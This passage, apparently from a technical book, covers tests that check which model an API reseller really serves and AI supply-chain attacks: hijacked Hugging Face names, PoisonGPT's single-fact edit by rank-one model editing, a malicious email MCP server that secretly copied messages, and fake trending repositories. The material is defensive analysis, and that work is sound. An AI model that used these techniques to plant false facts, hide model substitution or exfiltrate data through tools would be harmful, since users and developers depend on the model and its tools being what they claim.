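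Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model in the same way, an endpoint answer resembles a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other, and the terms cancel to zero. If the endpoint runs something else, answers from different sources are usually less alike than answers from the same source, and the MMD is positive.

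Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the endpoint answers "red" 40% of the time and "blue" 60%. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two reference answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two endpoint answers match 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), and a mixed pair matches 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46, or 0.18.

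Even for an honest endpoint, the measured MMD is never exactly zero, because the tester has only a few hundred answers. A permutation test shows how large a value chance alone can produce. The tester pools both sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and computes the MMD between the groups. After repeating this a thousand times, the tester rejects the claim that both original sets came from the same source if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An honest endpoint will fail this test about 5% of the time.

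Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). With ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. The test also detected every swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. It was much less able to detect a drop from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, which most users would accept.

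### The 2024 audit of hosted Llama models

In summer 2024 the same researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as the genuine model. They repeated each test ten times to limit the effect of luck, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of the repeats. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost a dollar or less.

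Eleven endpoints from five of the nine companies failed, including all four of Perplexity's. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

The MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the genuine model was 0.03, about as large as the MMD between genuine Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity could still have been running the right weights but sampling less randomly than the customer had asked. That would fit the examples that the researchers printed, in which Perplexity's endpoint continued a reference to a book about horror films with the same publisher and year all three times, while the genuine model's continuations varied.

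A large MMD doesn't always mean worse answers. On programming questions, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Together AI passed every test, even though it was one of only two companies that disclosed a change likely to affect answers, in its case lower precision. The test may have missed the change, or Together AI may not have applied it to these endpoints.

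### When only some requests go elsewhere

A dishonest provider can send a randomly chosen share e of requests to a cheaper model and answer the rest with the model it claims to use.

This makes an MMD test much less effective. A kernel in effect describes each answer by a list of numbers, and the MMD, as Gao and colleagues define it, is the squared distance between the average list for the reference and the average list for the endpoint. If only a share e of answers comes from the substitute, the endpoint's average moves only a fraction e of the way towards the substitute's. The distance is then e times what full substitution would produce, and the MMD is e² times. Chance also moves the average of n answers, by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To detect the substitution, e must exceed some constant divided by √n, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/e².

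Detecting a provider that substitutes the model on one request in ten takes about a hundred times as many answers as detecting one that does so on every request. If a tenth of the colour requests go to the substitute, the endpoint answers "red" 67% of the time instead of 70%, and the MMD falls from 0.18 under full substitution to 0.0018. A tester who accepts 5% false alarms and wants an 80% chance of catching the provider needs about 40 answers from each side under full substitution, but about 3,750 when only a tenth of requests are substituted. Similarly, an alteration that Gao and colleagues' test could catch with 250 answers would take about 25,000 if it affected only one request in ten.

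Providers have an incentive to substitute only some of their traffic, which makes detection harder. A provider that diverts a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model keeps about a tenth of the savings from full substitution, but each answer gives the tester only about a hundredth as much evidence.

However, the 1/e² rule applies to tests that compare averages. If each of the substitute's answers were unmistakable, the tester would need to receive only one. If the substitute answered one request in ten, 29 requests would give a 95% chance of receiving at least one such answer (1 − 0.9^29). Real answers are seldom unmistakable, but several later tests need fewer requests because they look for answers that the claimed model would rarely give.

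### Ranking one answer against a hundred

Asking the same question ten times costs money and doesn't look like ordinary use. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask each question once in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The tester runs the claimed model locally and has it rank all possible next tokens at each position from most to least likely. The tester then scores the endpoint's answer by the ranks of the tokens it chose.

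The tester then generates many local answers to the same prompt and scores them in the same way. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking providers' calculations, gives 100 as the typical number. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the local scores, so over many prompts its ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The endpoint fails if its ranks bunch together, for instance because a smaller model often produces words to which the claimed model assigns low probability.

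Zhu and colleagues report that this rank test needs few queries and beats earlier methods at detecting lower precision, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution. The test requires a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it for GPT or Claude. Its prompts look like normal traffic, so it is harder for a provider to spot. However, the researchers said in the 2025 version of their paper that they had not tried it against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

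### Asking about facts that a model barely knows

KBF, the method Fang and colleagues used to test resellers, needs only the developer's official API as a reference, so it works for proprietary models. It relies on obscure facts with numerical answers. For example, a question might ask for the length of a little-known river. The model's answer can be wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong answer every time and other models give different ones.

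How well questions distinguish models depends on their difficulty. In a comparison of four models, other models matched 78–96% of a model's answers about common facts, so those questions barely distinguished the models. On very obscure facts, a model repeated only 39–45% of its own earlier answers. On moderately obscure facts, a model repeated 84–93% of its earlier answers, while other models matched only 44–79%.

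To build a test, the tester has the official model generate candidate questions, asks each one several times under different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The tester then asks the remaining questions again to measure how often the model's answers still change. For Claude Opus 4.6, this left 681 questions, with answers changing 4.3% of the time. Because that rate is an estimate, the test instead uses its upper 99% confidence limit, about 6.4%. An endpoint fails if it gives more mismatches than a 6.4% rate would plausibly produce, which means about 55 of the 681, or 8%.

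One reseller's Opus endpoint clearly failed, with a mismatch rate of 47.9%. Two others had rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, which the researchers marked as close to the threshold. The researchers counted both among the seven inconsistent endpoints in their field audit.

In their controlled trials with 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest endpoints. The 155 exclude substitutions with a model from a higher price class, which a cheating reseller has little reason to make. The researchers were testing their own method, and they ran only 16 honest trials. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarm in 16 trials. The researchers added 28 honest trials in September 2026, again without a false alarm. Over all 44 trials, a test with a false-alarm rate of about 7% would have that same 5% chance.

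An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of creating the questions. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only when 15–34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22–55% to a model of similar class, depending on the pair of models. A memory test could also miss a change that doesn't alter the weights. If resellers of Gemini-2.5-flash turned off its reasoning, as the CISPA researchers suspect, the model might still have recalled the same obscure facts.

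### Counting answers that don't fit

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed specifically for partial substitution. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. As in the rank test, the tester needs the claimed model's weights.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Even the model's own answers contain some unlikely tokens, and the tester can calculate how many to expect. For each position t in an answer, let s_t be the surprisal of the chosen token, H_t the average surprisal if the model itself were choosing, and σ_t² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

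z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

An answer from the claimed model should have a z close to 0 and rarely above 3, while an answer from another model may have a much higher z.

Honest providers complicate the test because they use different settings for temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A higher temperature makes every answer a little more surprising, whereas partial substitution makes a few answers very surprising and leaves the rest unchanged. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's z scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

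The tester sets the threshold by running the same procedure on local answers under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use. In the main trials, which covered two models with short and long answers, an endpoint failed if more than five to eight of its 200 answers scored above 3. If a tenth of requests go to a substitute, it produces about 20 of the 200 answers, so the test will usually detect the substitution if at least 30–45% of the substitute's answers score above 3.

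Detection depends on the substitute. At this rate, with 200 requests, the test caught DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in place of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B every time. When an outside provider ran Qwen's previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the test caught it in 33% of audits with short answers and 69% with long ones. When the same release ran on Alibaba's own platform, the test almost never caught it with long answers, even at 400 requests and a 25% share. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and answer length, the detection rate was at least 69%.

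On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was 6.9% at worst. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics chip. The researchers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, evaluated their own method. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from substitutes with locally generated ones, so nobody has yet shown that the test catches an actual reseller.

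The results also depend on which settings the tester accepts as honest. Some providers apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When the researchers did not accept such penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. Accepting them reduced the test's false-alarm rate to 3.5% or less.

Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests on short answers, with thresholds that allowed for the same range of honest settings. At a 10% share and 200 requests, neither test ever detected the substitution. The 1/e² rule predicts roughly this result for the MMD test, though the test's inventors might have adapted it better.

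### Watching which tools an agent picks

Agents often return an action instead of text, such as a request to use a calendar tool. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool to identify it. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job and doesn't say which to use. For example, it asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers three calendar tools with different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools, which they probably acquired in training.

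The full test uses 20 situations of this kind and repeats each one 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. For each situation, it calculates how often the model chose each tool, then adds up the squared differences between the endpoint's frequencies and the reference's. This is an MMD with a simple kernel, and the test sets its threshold by permutation. The 1,000 requests usually cost less than a dollar. Among 36 small open models, the test distinguished all 630 pairs and never rejected a model compared with itself. It did equally well on nine OpenAI models.

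Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a provider adds its own system prompt. They kept the weights of five models fixed and tried three system messages: a blank space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The MMD test wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 trials (67%), the rank test in 8 (53%), and AgentProv in 1 (7%). Even with the blank space, the MMD test was wrong on three of the five models.

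Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five models and six setups that varied the role prompt, the temperature and whether the model received extra documents. Both comparisons included LLMmap, the fingerprinting method used in the CISPA audit of shadow APIs. The table shows how often each test rejected an endpoint running the right model.

| Test | Trials by Fang and colleagues | Trials by Wang and colleagues |
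|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 29 of 30 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | not tested | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 19 of 30 | 3 of 15 |
| KBF | 0 of 30 | not tested |
| AgentProv | not tested | 1 of 15 |

Each team's own method performed best in its own trials, and neither team tested the other's method. AgentProv had only 15 trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 30%. But the two teams agree about the MMD test, and its design explains their result because added instructions change the words it compares.

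The shadow API audit measured its low false-alarm rate on clean endpoints. Fang and colleagues found a much higher rate with LLMmap, but they used the method differently, so their rate doesn't apply directly to the audit. Their result still strengthens the suspicion that hidden instructions caused some of the audit's 11 mismatches.

False alarms also make a failed test weaker evidence of substitution. If a tenth of endpoints ran the wrong model, every endpoint added a system prompt, and each test caught every substitution, only about 14% of the endpoints that failed the MMD test would be running the wrong model. For AgentProv, the figure would be just over 60%.

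Whether these results count as false alarms depends on what the customer wants to know. If a customer wants to accuse a reseller of switching models, an alarm caused by a system prompt is an error. But a customer checking whether last month's safety results still apply would want that alarm, because a new system prompt can change how the model behaves. AgentProv's insensitivity to prompts is therefore an advantage for detecting a switched model but a weakness for checking whether safety results still apply. For example, Grok might well have passed its test throughout the prompt changes of 2025.

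The tests also disagree on real endpoints. Wang and colleagues tried them on nine from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test two and the MMD test one. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests that the provider had added text, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. That fits the researchers' claim that AgentProv ignores small additions, but they don't know what any of the nine providers ran.

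AgentProv remains weak against partial substitution. In a test that mixed GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, it detected the switch when 60% of requests went to the substitute but not at 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it missed the switch even at 60%. The measured distances follow the 1/e² rule closely. For the GPT-4o pair, the squared distance was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ under full substitution and 0.75 × 10⁻⁵, due to sampling noise, under none. If the excess over that noise scales with the square of the substituted share, the squared distance should be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 60% substitution and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 30%. The measured values were 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues find a limit of this kind reassuring because the provider has to run the genuine model for many requests, but a reseller that substitutes half of them undetected would still save a lot of money.

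### Why some researchers want more than tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that customers can't rely on software tests alone. Tests that use only the output text need many queries and can miss small changes or partial substitution. Log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely each token was, contain far more information. Chauvin and colleagues used them in hourly monitoring to find changes with a single-letter prompt. But many APIs don't return them, and Cai and colleagues found that they vary with the hardware and software, even for the same model. Testers therefore have to allow for some variation to avoid accusing honest providers, and may then miss a slight change in the weights.

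KBF and API-TAIL, which came later, address part of this criticism because both can catch some partial substitution at low cost. But the provider still controls everything except the question. A provider that recognises a test can use the advertised model until the test ends, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary-looking questions and replacing them often, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that KBF gives no guarantee against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly.

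### Attestation by hardware

Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is to have the hardware report which model it is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Even the operator, who owns the computer, is supposed to be locked out. A check usually works as follows:

1. As the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software before running it and stores the hash where later programs can't overwrite it. This is called measurement. The measured software can then hash the file of weights as it loads the model.
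2. The user sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip writes a report containing the hashes, the random number and a public key for an encrypted connection. It signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If they match, the user sends requests over the connection that belongs to the key in the report.

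A genuine report alone would show only that the right model is running somewhere. When the encrypted connection is tied to the report, the user also knows that the request goes to the software inside the protected area and the answer comes from it.

The user also has to know which hashes to expect. Anyone can hash the published weights of an open model. For a proprietary model, the developer could publish the hash without revealing the weights, and an auditor could report the hash of the weights it tested. Customers could then check whether an old test result applies to the weights they are being served. Somebody also has to publish the software's source code in a form that others can inspect and rebuild exactly. Otherwise, the software's hash only identifies a program whose behaviour nobody outside the company knows.

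Cai and colleagues measured how much a protected environment slows a model and judged the slowdown modest. Much of it comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip, so a large model that spends most of its time calculating should slow proportionally less. Attestation can also cover every request, unlike a statistical test. If the user checks the report for each connection, a provider can't swap the model on 10% of requests and rely on sampling noise to hide it.

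Attestation still requires trust in the chip, because the operator has physical access to the machine and can take it apart. Anyone who extracted the signing key could produce validly signed reports about software that never ran. Manufacturers can revoke a key once they learn of the attack, but users would already have relied on the false reports.

The operator also has to cooperate, and a reseller that substitutes models has a strong reason to refuse. Even an honest reseller of GPT or Claude can't issue the report itself, because the models run on somebody else's computers. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to issue it, and the reseller would have to pass along the customer's encrypted connection without decrypting it. That would prevent the reseller from rewriting prompts or switching models, but the developer would also have to accept the resale, which its terms usually forbid.

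Even a correct report covers only what the hardware and its software have measured. A system prompt normally arrives with each request, so the operator can change it without affecting the hash of the weights. A hash of Grok's weights would have matched throughout its prompt failures in 2025. The designers could include the prompt, tool descriptions and safeguards in the measured software, but the operator would then have to publish new hashes for every small edit. The report would still not cover tools that run on other computers.

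Routing causes a similar problem. If a classifier outside the protected area sends some requests to a smaller model on another machine, that machine can issue a valid attestation report for the smaller model. A customer who checks only the first connection of the day won't notice. Attestation also doesn't detect faults in approved software. The precision fault that made Claude drop likely words in August 2025 came from the intended software, so the hashes would have matched even though the answers got worse.

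### Proofs of inference

Cryptography lets users check the calculation without trusting the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof, and a provider that used a different model can't feasibly construct a valid one. A provider that substituted another model for only some answers would be caught the first time it had to prove one of them.

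The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, and in 2024 they judged such methods too slow for large language models. A chatbot makes one prediction for every token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 predictions by a much larger model. Researchers have since designed proof systems specifically for language models, so the 2022 figure is out of date. But proofs still add a large calculation to every answer, while attestation lets the model run at close to its normal speed. Proofs also need the provider's cooperation, and they cover the system prompt only if the provider commits to that as well.

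Checking takes fewer resources if the provider reveals the random numbers its software used to pick each token. A checker with the same weights and random numbers can rerun a request and should get nearly the same tokens, though small numerical differences between machines can change some of them. *DiFR* contrasts this kind of check with the MMD and rank tests, which compare only overall patterns. The checker could rerun a random sample of past requests, so the provider wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. Because the checker needs the weights, this method suits open models, or an outside auditor who has been given access by the developer.

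## Inherited names and copied packages: Hugging Face accounts and postmark-mcp

Fingerprint tests and attestation apply to a model that is already running. Before that, somebody has to download the model and its tools from a public site, where software usually finds them by name.

### How software turns a name into files

Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing AI models. Each model has a name in the form Author/ModelName and its own Git repository, which keeps past versions of its files. The repository contains the model's weights and settings, and sometimes code that runs when somebody loads the model. To use a model, a developer writes its name into a program, which downloads the newest version under that name when it runs.

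A program uses the name to find the files, but what it downloads depends on who holds the author's account and what they last uploaded. npm, the main registry where JavaScript programmers share packages of code, works in much the same way. If a request gives only a package's name, npm sends the newest release. A developer may have chosen the package because of a good benchmark result or a colleague's recommendation, but the request doesn't specify the version that was tested or recommended.

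### Abandoned accounts on Hugging Face

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that after a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's full name.

If the author deletes the account, programs that request the model get an error until somebody claims the name, so their developers have a chance to notice. The change is harder to spot when the author first transfers the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nobody has to update their code. But if the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads at the old address takes priority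 over the redirect, and programs switch to it without getting an error.

A transferred model keeps its likes and download counts, according to *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. (A buyer of a popular repository would inherit them too.) The stranger's copy therefore starts with no visible reputation, and the one Saraf and Balassiano uploaded had 0 likes. A person looking at its page might have become suspicious, but a program that fetches a model by name doesn't check its likes.

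The researchers demonstrated the problem on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. Its catalogue lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Several models still had the check mark although the accounts that had published them no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these accounts and, in place of the files Google had verified, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the environment hosting the model.

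This environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers the permissions of the customer's endpoint and initial access to that customer's systems. They removed their code after each demonstration.

Saraf and Balassiano also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, and in thousands of projects on GitHub, including some popular ones. They don't name the projects or report any attack by a criminal, so their work doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

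The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names, but if the scan looks only for missing authors, it could miss a name that a stranger claimed within hours. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* says that Microsoft also took steps but does not specify them. Saraf and Balassiano mention no change by Microsoft or Hugging Face and warn that the underlying risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone. A user in the 2026 forum thread searched Hugging Face's public documentation but could not find out what happens to an organisation's old name after a rename.

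### PoisonGPT and the missing letter

Attackers can also use a new name that people may mistake for a trusted one, instead of taking over an abandoned name. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how their company, Mithril Security, altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The altered model gave a false answer when asked who first set foot on the moon, but its answers to other questions stayed largely the same.

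They used a method called Rank-One Model Editing. In one layer of the model, a matrix of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which represents a subject, into another list that represents what the model recalls about that subject. The method replaces W with

W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)uᵀ.

k₀ represents "first man who landed on the moon", and v₀ is the output that leads the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin". The list u satisfies uᵀk₀ = 1, so W′k₀ equals v₀. The method also chooses u to make uᵀk close to zero for most other subjects, so W′k stays close to Wk and the model recalls the same things about them as before.

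The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon landing. But a general knowledge test would have been little better at detecting it, because if one question in 10,000 concerned the first man on the moon, the edit would lower the score by 0.01 of a percentage point.

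The demonstration was also less deceptive than a real attack. The AI Incident Database records that the fake page said it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. The page didn't mention that the model was rigged, however. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security disclosed the demonstration. Mithril was developing a product to prove where models come from, so it had an interest in showing that people needed one.

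Huynh and Hardouin did not think the false name was difficult to defend against, because it relied on a user's mistake and Hugging Face let only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the correct name. Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano showed that this protection lasts only as long as the account does, so a developer who spelled an abandoned name correctly could still get a stranger's model.

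### An email connector that changed after 15 versions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, each with a description that the model reads, and carries out the actions the agent requests.

In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had its own MCP server on GitHub under the same name. The security company Koi, which discovered the problem, says the developer copied Postmark's code for the npm version.

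The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked as they were supposed to. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the developer. These emails could include invoices, internal memos and password reset links. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

An agent had no way to notice the change. When it asked the tool to email a customer, the tool added the extra recipient, passed the message to Postmark and reported success. Because this happened after the agent's request, the added address didn't appear in the conversation. The model's weights and system prompt were unchanged, so testing them would have given the usual result. Postmark's delivery logs could reveal the copying, and both companies advised users to check them.

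Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package". The company had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, which left the name free for anyone to take. A developer who typed "postmark-mcp" into npm had spelled the name correctly and could easily have assumed that the package was official.

Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm. Koi also guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These figures assume that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use and each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Nobody has published a measured figure. Download counts usually include automated copying and repeated installations, so the number of victims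 may have been far lower.

The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed continued to forward users' email.

### What 15 good versions were worth

The package's good record was deserved, since the early versions worked and contained no known malicious code. Snyk's security advisory *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists only version 1.0.16 and later as malicious. A reviewer who carefully read the code of version 1.0.15 would have been right to approve it. Only the package's name was misleading from the start. The developer appeared to use his real name and had other legitimate projects on GitHub.

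According to ThaiCERT, the developer uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September, only two days before the malicious version, which suggests that a package can build up a long list of versions within days. The download figures are also consistent with a short life, since at 1,500 a week the package would reach 1,643 in less than eight days. Koi's report instead gives the impression that people had relied on the tool for a long time, and warns that such a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it changes.

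Even taken at face value, 15 good versions are weak evidence that the next one will be good. The formula used earlier for an agent with a clean record, 1/(n + 2), gives a 1/17 chance, or about 6%, that the next version is bad. A company that had sent 10,000 emails through version 1.0.15 would have excellent evidence about that version but almost none about what the developer would publish next.

The calculation is too generous if the developer planned the theft from the start. Postmark believes he did, and says he "built trust over 15 versions". In that case, the good versions were part of the attack, not independent trials. Koi thought he might have changed his mind later, perhaps because of money trouble or an offer, but users would have seen the same 15 versions either way.

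### Copies with false popularity in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 combined a copied product with fake signs of popularity. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS had published a fake version on Hugging Face, copying OpenAI's description word for word (The Hacker News, 2026). Open-OSS also added instructions to run a program that installed software to steal passwords and other data from Windows computers.

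The copy reached first place among Hugging Face's trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks somebody almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The true number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the model after HiddenLayer reported it.

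The other incident involved a genuine MCP server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from Oura's smart rings. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how attackers copied the server and used at least five fake GitHub accounts to pose as contributors and publish more copies. The attackers then got public directories of MCP servers to list a version that stole passwords. Its source code matched the original, and the malicious program was in an extra file included with the download, so reading the source code alone would not have revealed it. Straiker, which sells protection against such attacks, blames an established criminal operation, but nobody else appears to have confirmed this.

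Both fakes were closer to PoisonGPT than to postmark-mcp, because the attackers relied on a resemblance to something genuine. In hours or months, the attackers also produced the kind of evidence that is supposed to come from years of satisfied users. Likes, downloads and contributor lists are useful only if they are hard to fake, and in these cases they evidently weren't.

### Which defence stops which attack

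Four defences come up often in discussions of these attacks. The table shows how each would have worked in the three main cases.

| Defence | Reclaimed Hugging Face account | PoisonGPT | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version by hash | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Protects people already using a harmless version |
| Signed publication | Stops it if the program expects the old author's key | Helps only if the user knows EleutherAI's key | Doesn't stop the change |
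| Reserving retired names | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| New approval when a description changes | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Probably doesn't stop it |

**Pinning** means requesting one exact version of the files. On Hugging Face, a developer can add a commit identifier to the model's name. Git computes this identifier by hashing that version's files and the history before it. If someone takes over the account and uploads different files, the identifier won't match and the request will fail, so the program won't load the wrong model. A label such as "main" or "v1" doesn't protect against this, because whoever controls the account can attach it to other files.

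A pinned request also fails if the author has deleted the model and nobody has replaced it. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend checking the model for malicious code and then keeping a copy in storage that the customer controls.

Pinning keeps the files the same, whether they are good or bad. A school that pinned PoisonGPT would keep teaching its pupils the same false fact. People who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have been safe, but anyone who first installed and pinned it on 18 September would have kept the version that stole emails. The hash also doesn't cover anything the pinned code downloads later. The fake Privacy Filter got its commands from a public web page, so the attackers could have changed what it did without altering the pinned files.

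With **signed publication**, the user's software checks the author's signature on each release. This would stop a stranger who reclaimed an account if the software remembered the old author's key. If Hugging Face instead signed releases for whoever currently held the account, the stranger's model would also get a valid signature.

The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the 15 before it. A signature tied to Postmark's verified company identity would have been more useful, because users could have seen that even the first version lacked it. But they would have had to know that Postmark signed its packages, and Postmark had no packages on npm. A signed record of the source code behind each release could also have shown that the package didn't come from Postmark's repository.

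Reserving retired names is the most direct defense against Model Namespace Reuse, and it protects even users who have never heard of the problem. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when an owner renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the combination of the old account name and the repository name if the account had a public repository with more than 100 clones in the previous week, or one above a similar threshold for automated use. Less popular projects get no such protection, even if a hospital or a bank depends on them.

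Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype told Hackread that Model Namespace Reuse was "repo-jacking by another name", since people had long been taking over abandoned code repositories in the same way. Some package registries prevent this by putting a harmless placeholder under a deleted name. Hugging Face could do the same, but this wouldn't have helped with postmark-mcp, because nobody had used that name on npm before. Postmark could have prevented that attack by registering the name itself, but a company can't register every plausible name in every registry.

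**Asking for approval again** is meant for tools that change after a user has accepted them. An application might show each tool's description when the user installs an MCP server, then ask for approval again if a description changes. This would catch a server that adds a new ability or rewrites a description to include hidden instructions for the model. But Koi says the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16. If so, the description stayed the same and the user would not have been asked again.

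The application could ask for approval whenever the code changes. Users of postmark-mcp would then have approved up to 14 harmless updates before the malicious one, probably with less attention each time. I think restricting what the tool could do would have worked better. If the company's email system had blocked blind copies to unfamiliar addresses, the theft would have failed even if nobody noticed the malicious code.

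### The cost of pinning

A customer who pins a version also stops receiving security fixes automatically. Unit 42 reported a serious flaw in NeMo, NVIDIA's software library for building AI models. NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.3.2, but a program pinned to an affected earlier version would still have the flaw until its owner heard about the fix and changed the pinned version by hand. Organisations with hundreds of pinned packages can easily fall behind on these updates.

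Pinning model weights is usually worthwhile because they seldom need urgent security fixes, and their owner loses the benefit of earlier tests if they change. Connectors and libraries need fixes more often because they contain code that handles external data. Pinning them works well only if somebody regularly reviews new versions.

Waiting before adopting a new release is a possible compromise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi published its warning about postmark-mcp on 25 September. That was eight days after the malicious version came out. A company that held back every routine update for two weeks would have avoided that version, and could still have installed urgent security fixes at once. Koi says it found the added line with automated scanning, so waiting can work without other customers becoming victims first. But an attacker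 who knows about the delay can write code that stays inactive for a month.

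## False names among web agents: website visitors and agent cards

The developer of postmark-mcp had to get people to install his package before he could misuse Postmark's name. Visiting a website under a false name takes much less work. When a browser or an AI agent sends a request to a website, it usually includes a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the program. ChatGPT uses the name "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page for someone. Any other program can use the same name, because nothing in the text shows which program wrote it.

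### Admitting visitors by name

Weak checks used to be enough for websites because useful bots, such as search engine crawlers, only read pages. An agent that books a hotel also has to fill in forms. A site that wants these customers has to accept data from visitors it identifies as AI agents, according to *The AI Identity Dilemma* by Radware, a security company. Radware says attackers can get the same permission by copying ChatGPT's header and disguising their network address. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports that AI companies identify their agents in different ways, so an attacker can pick whichever is easiest to imitate.

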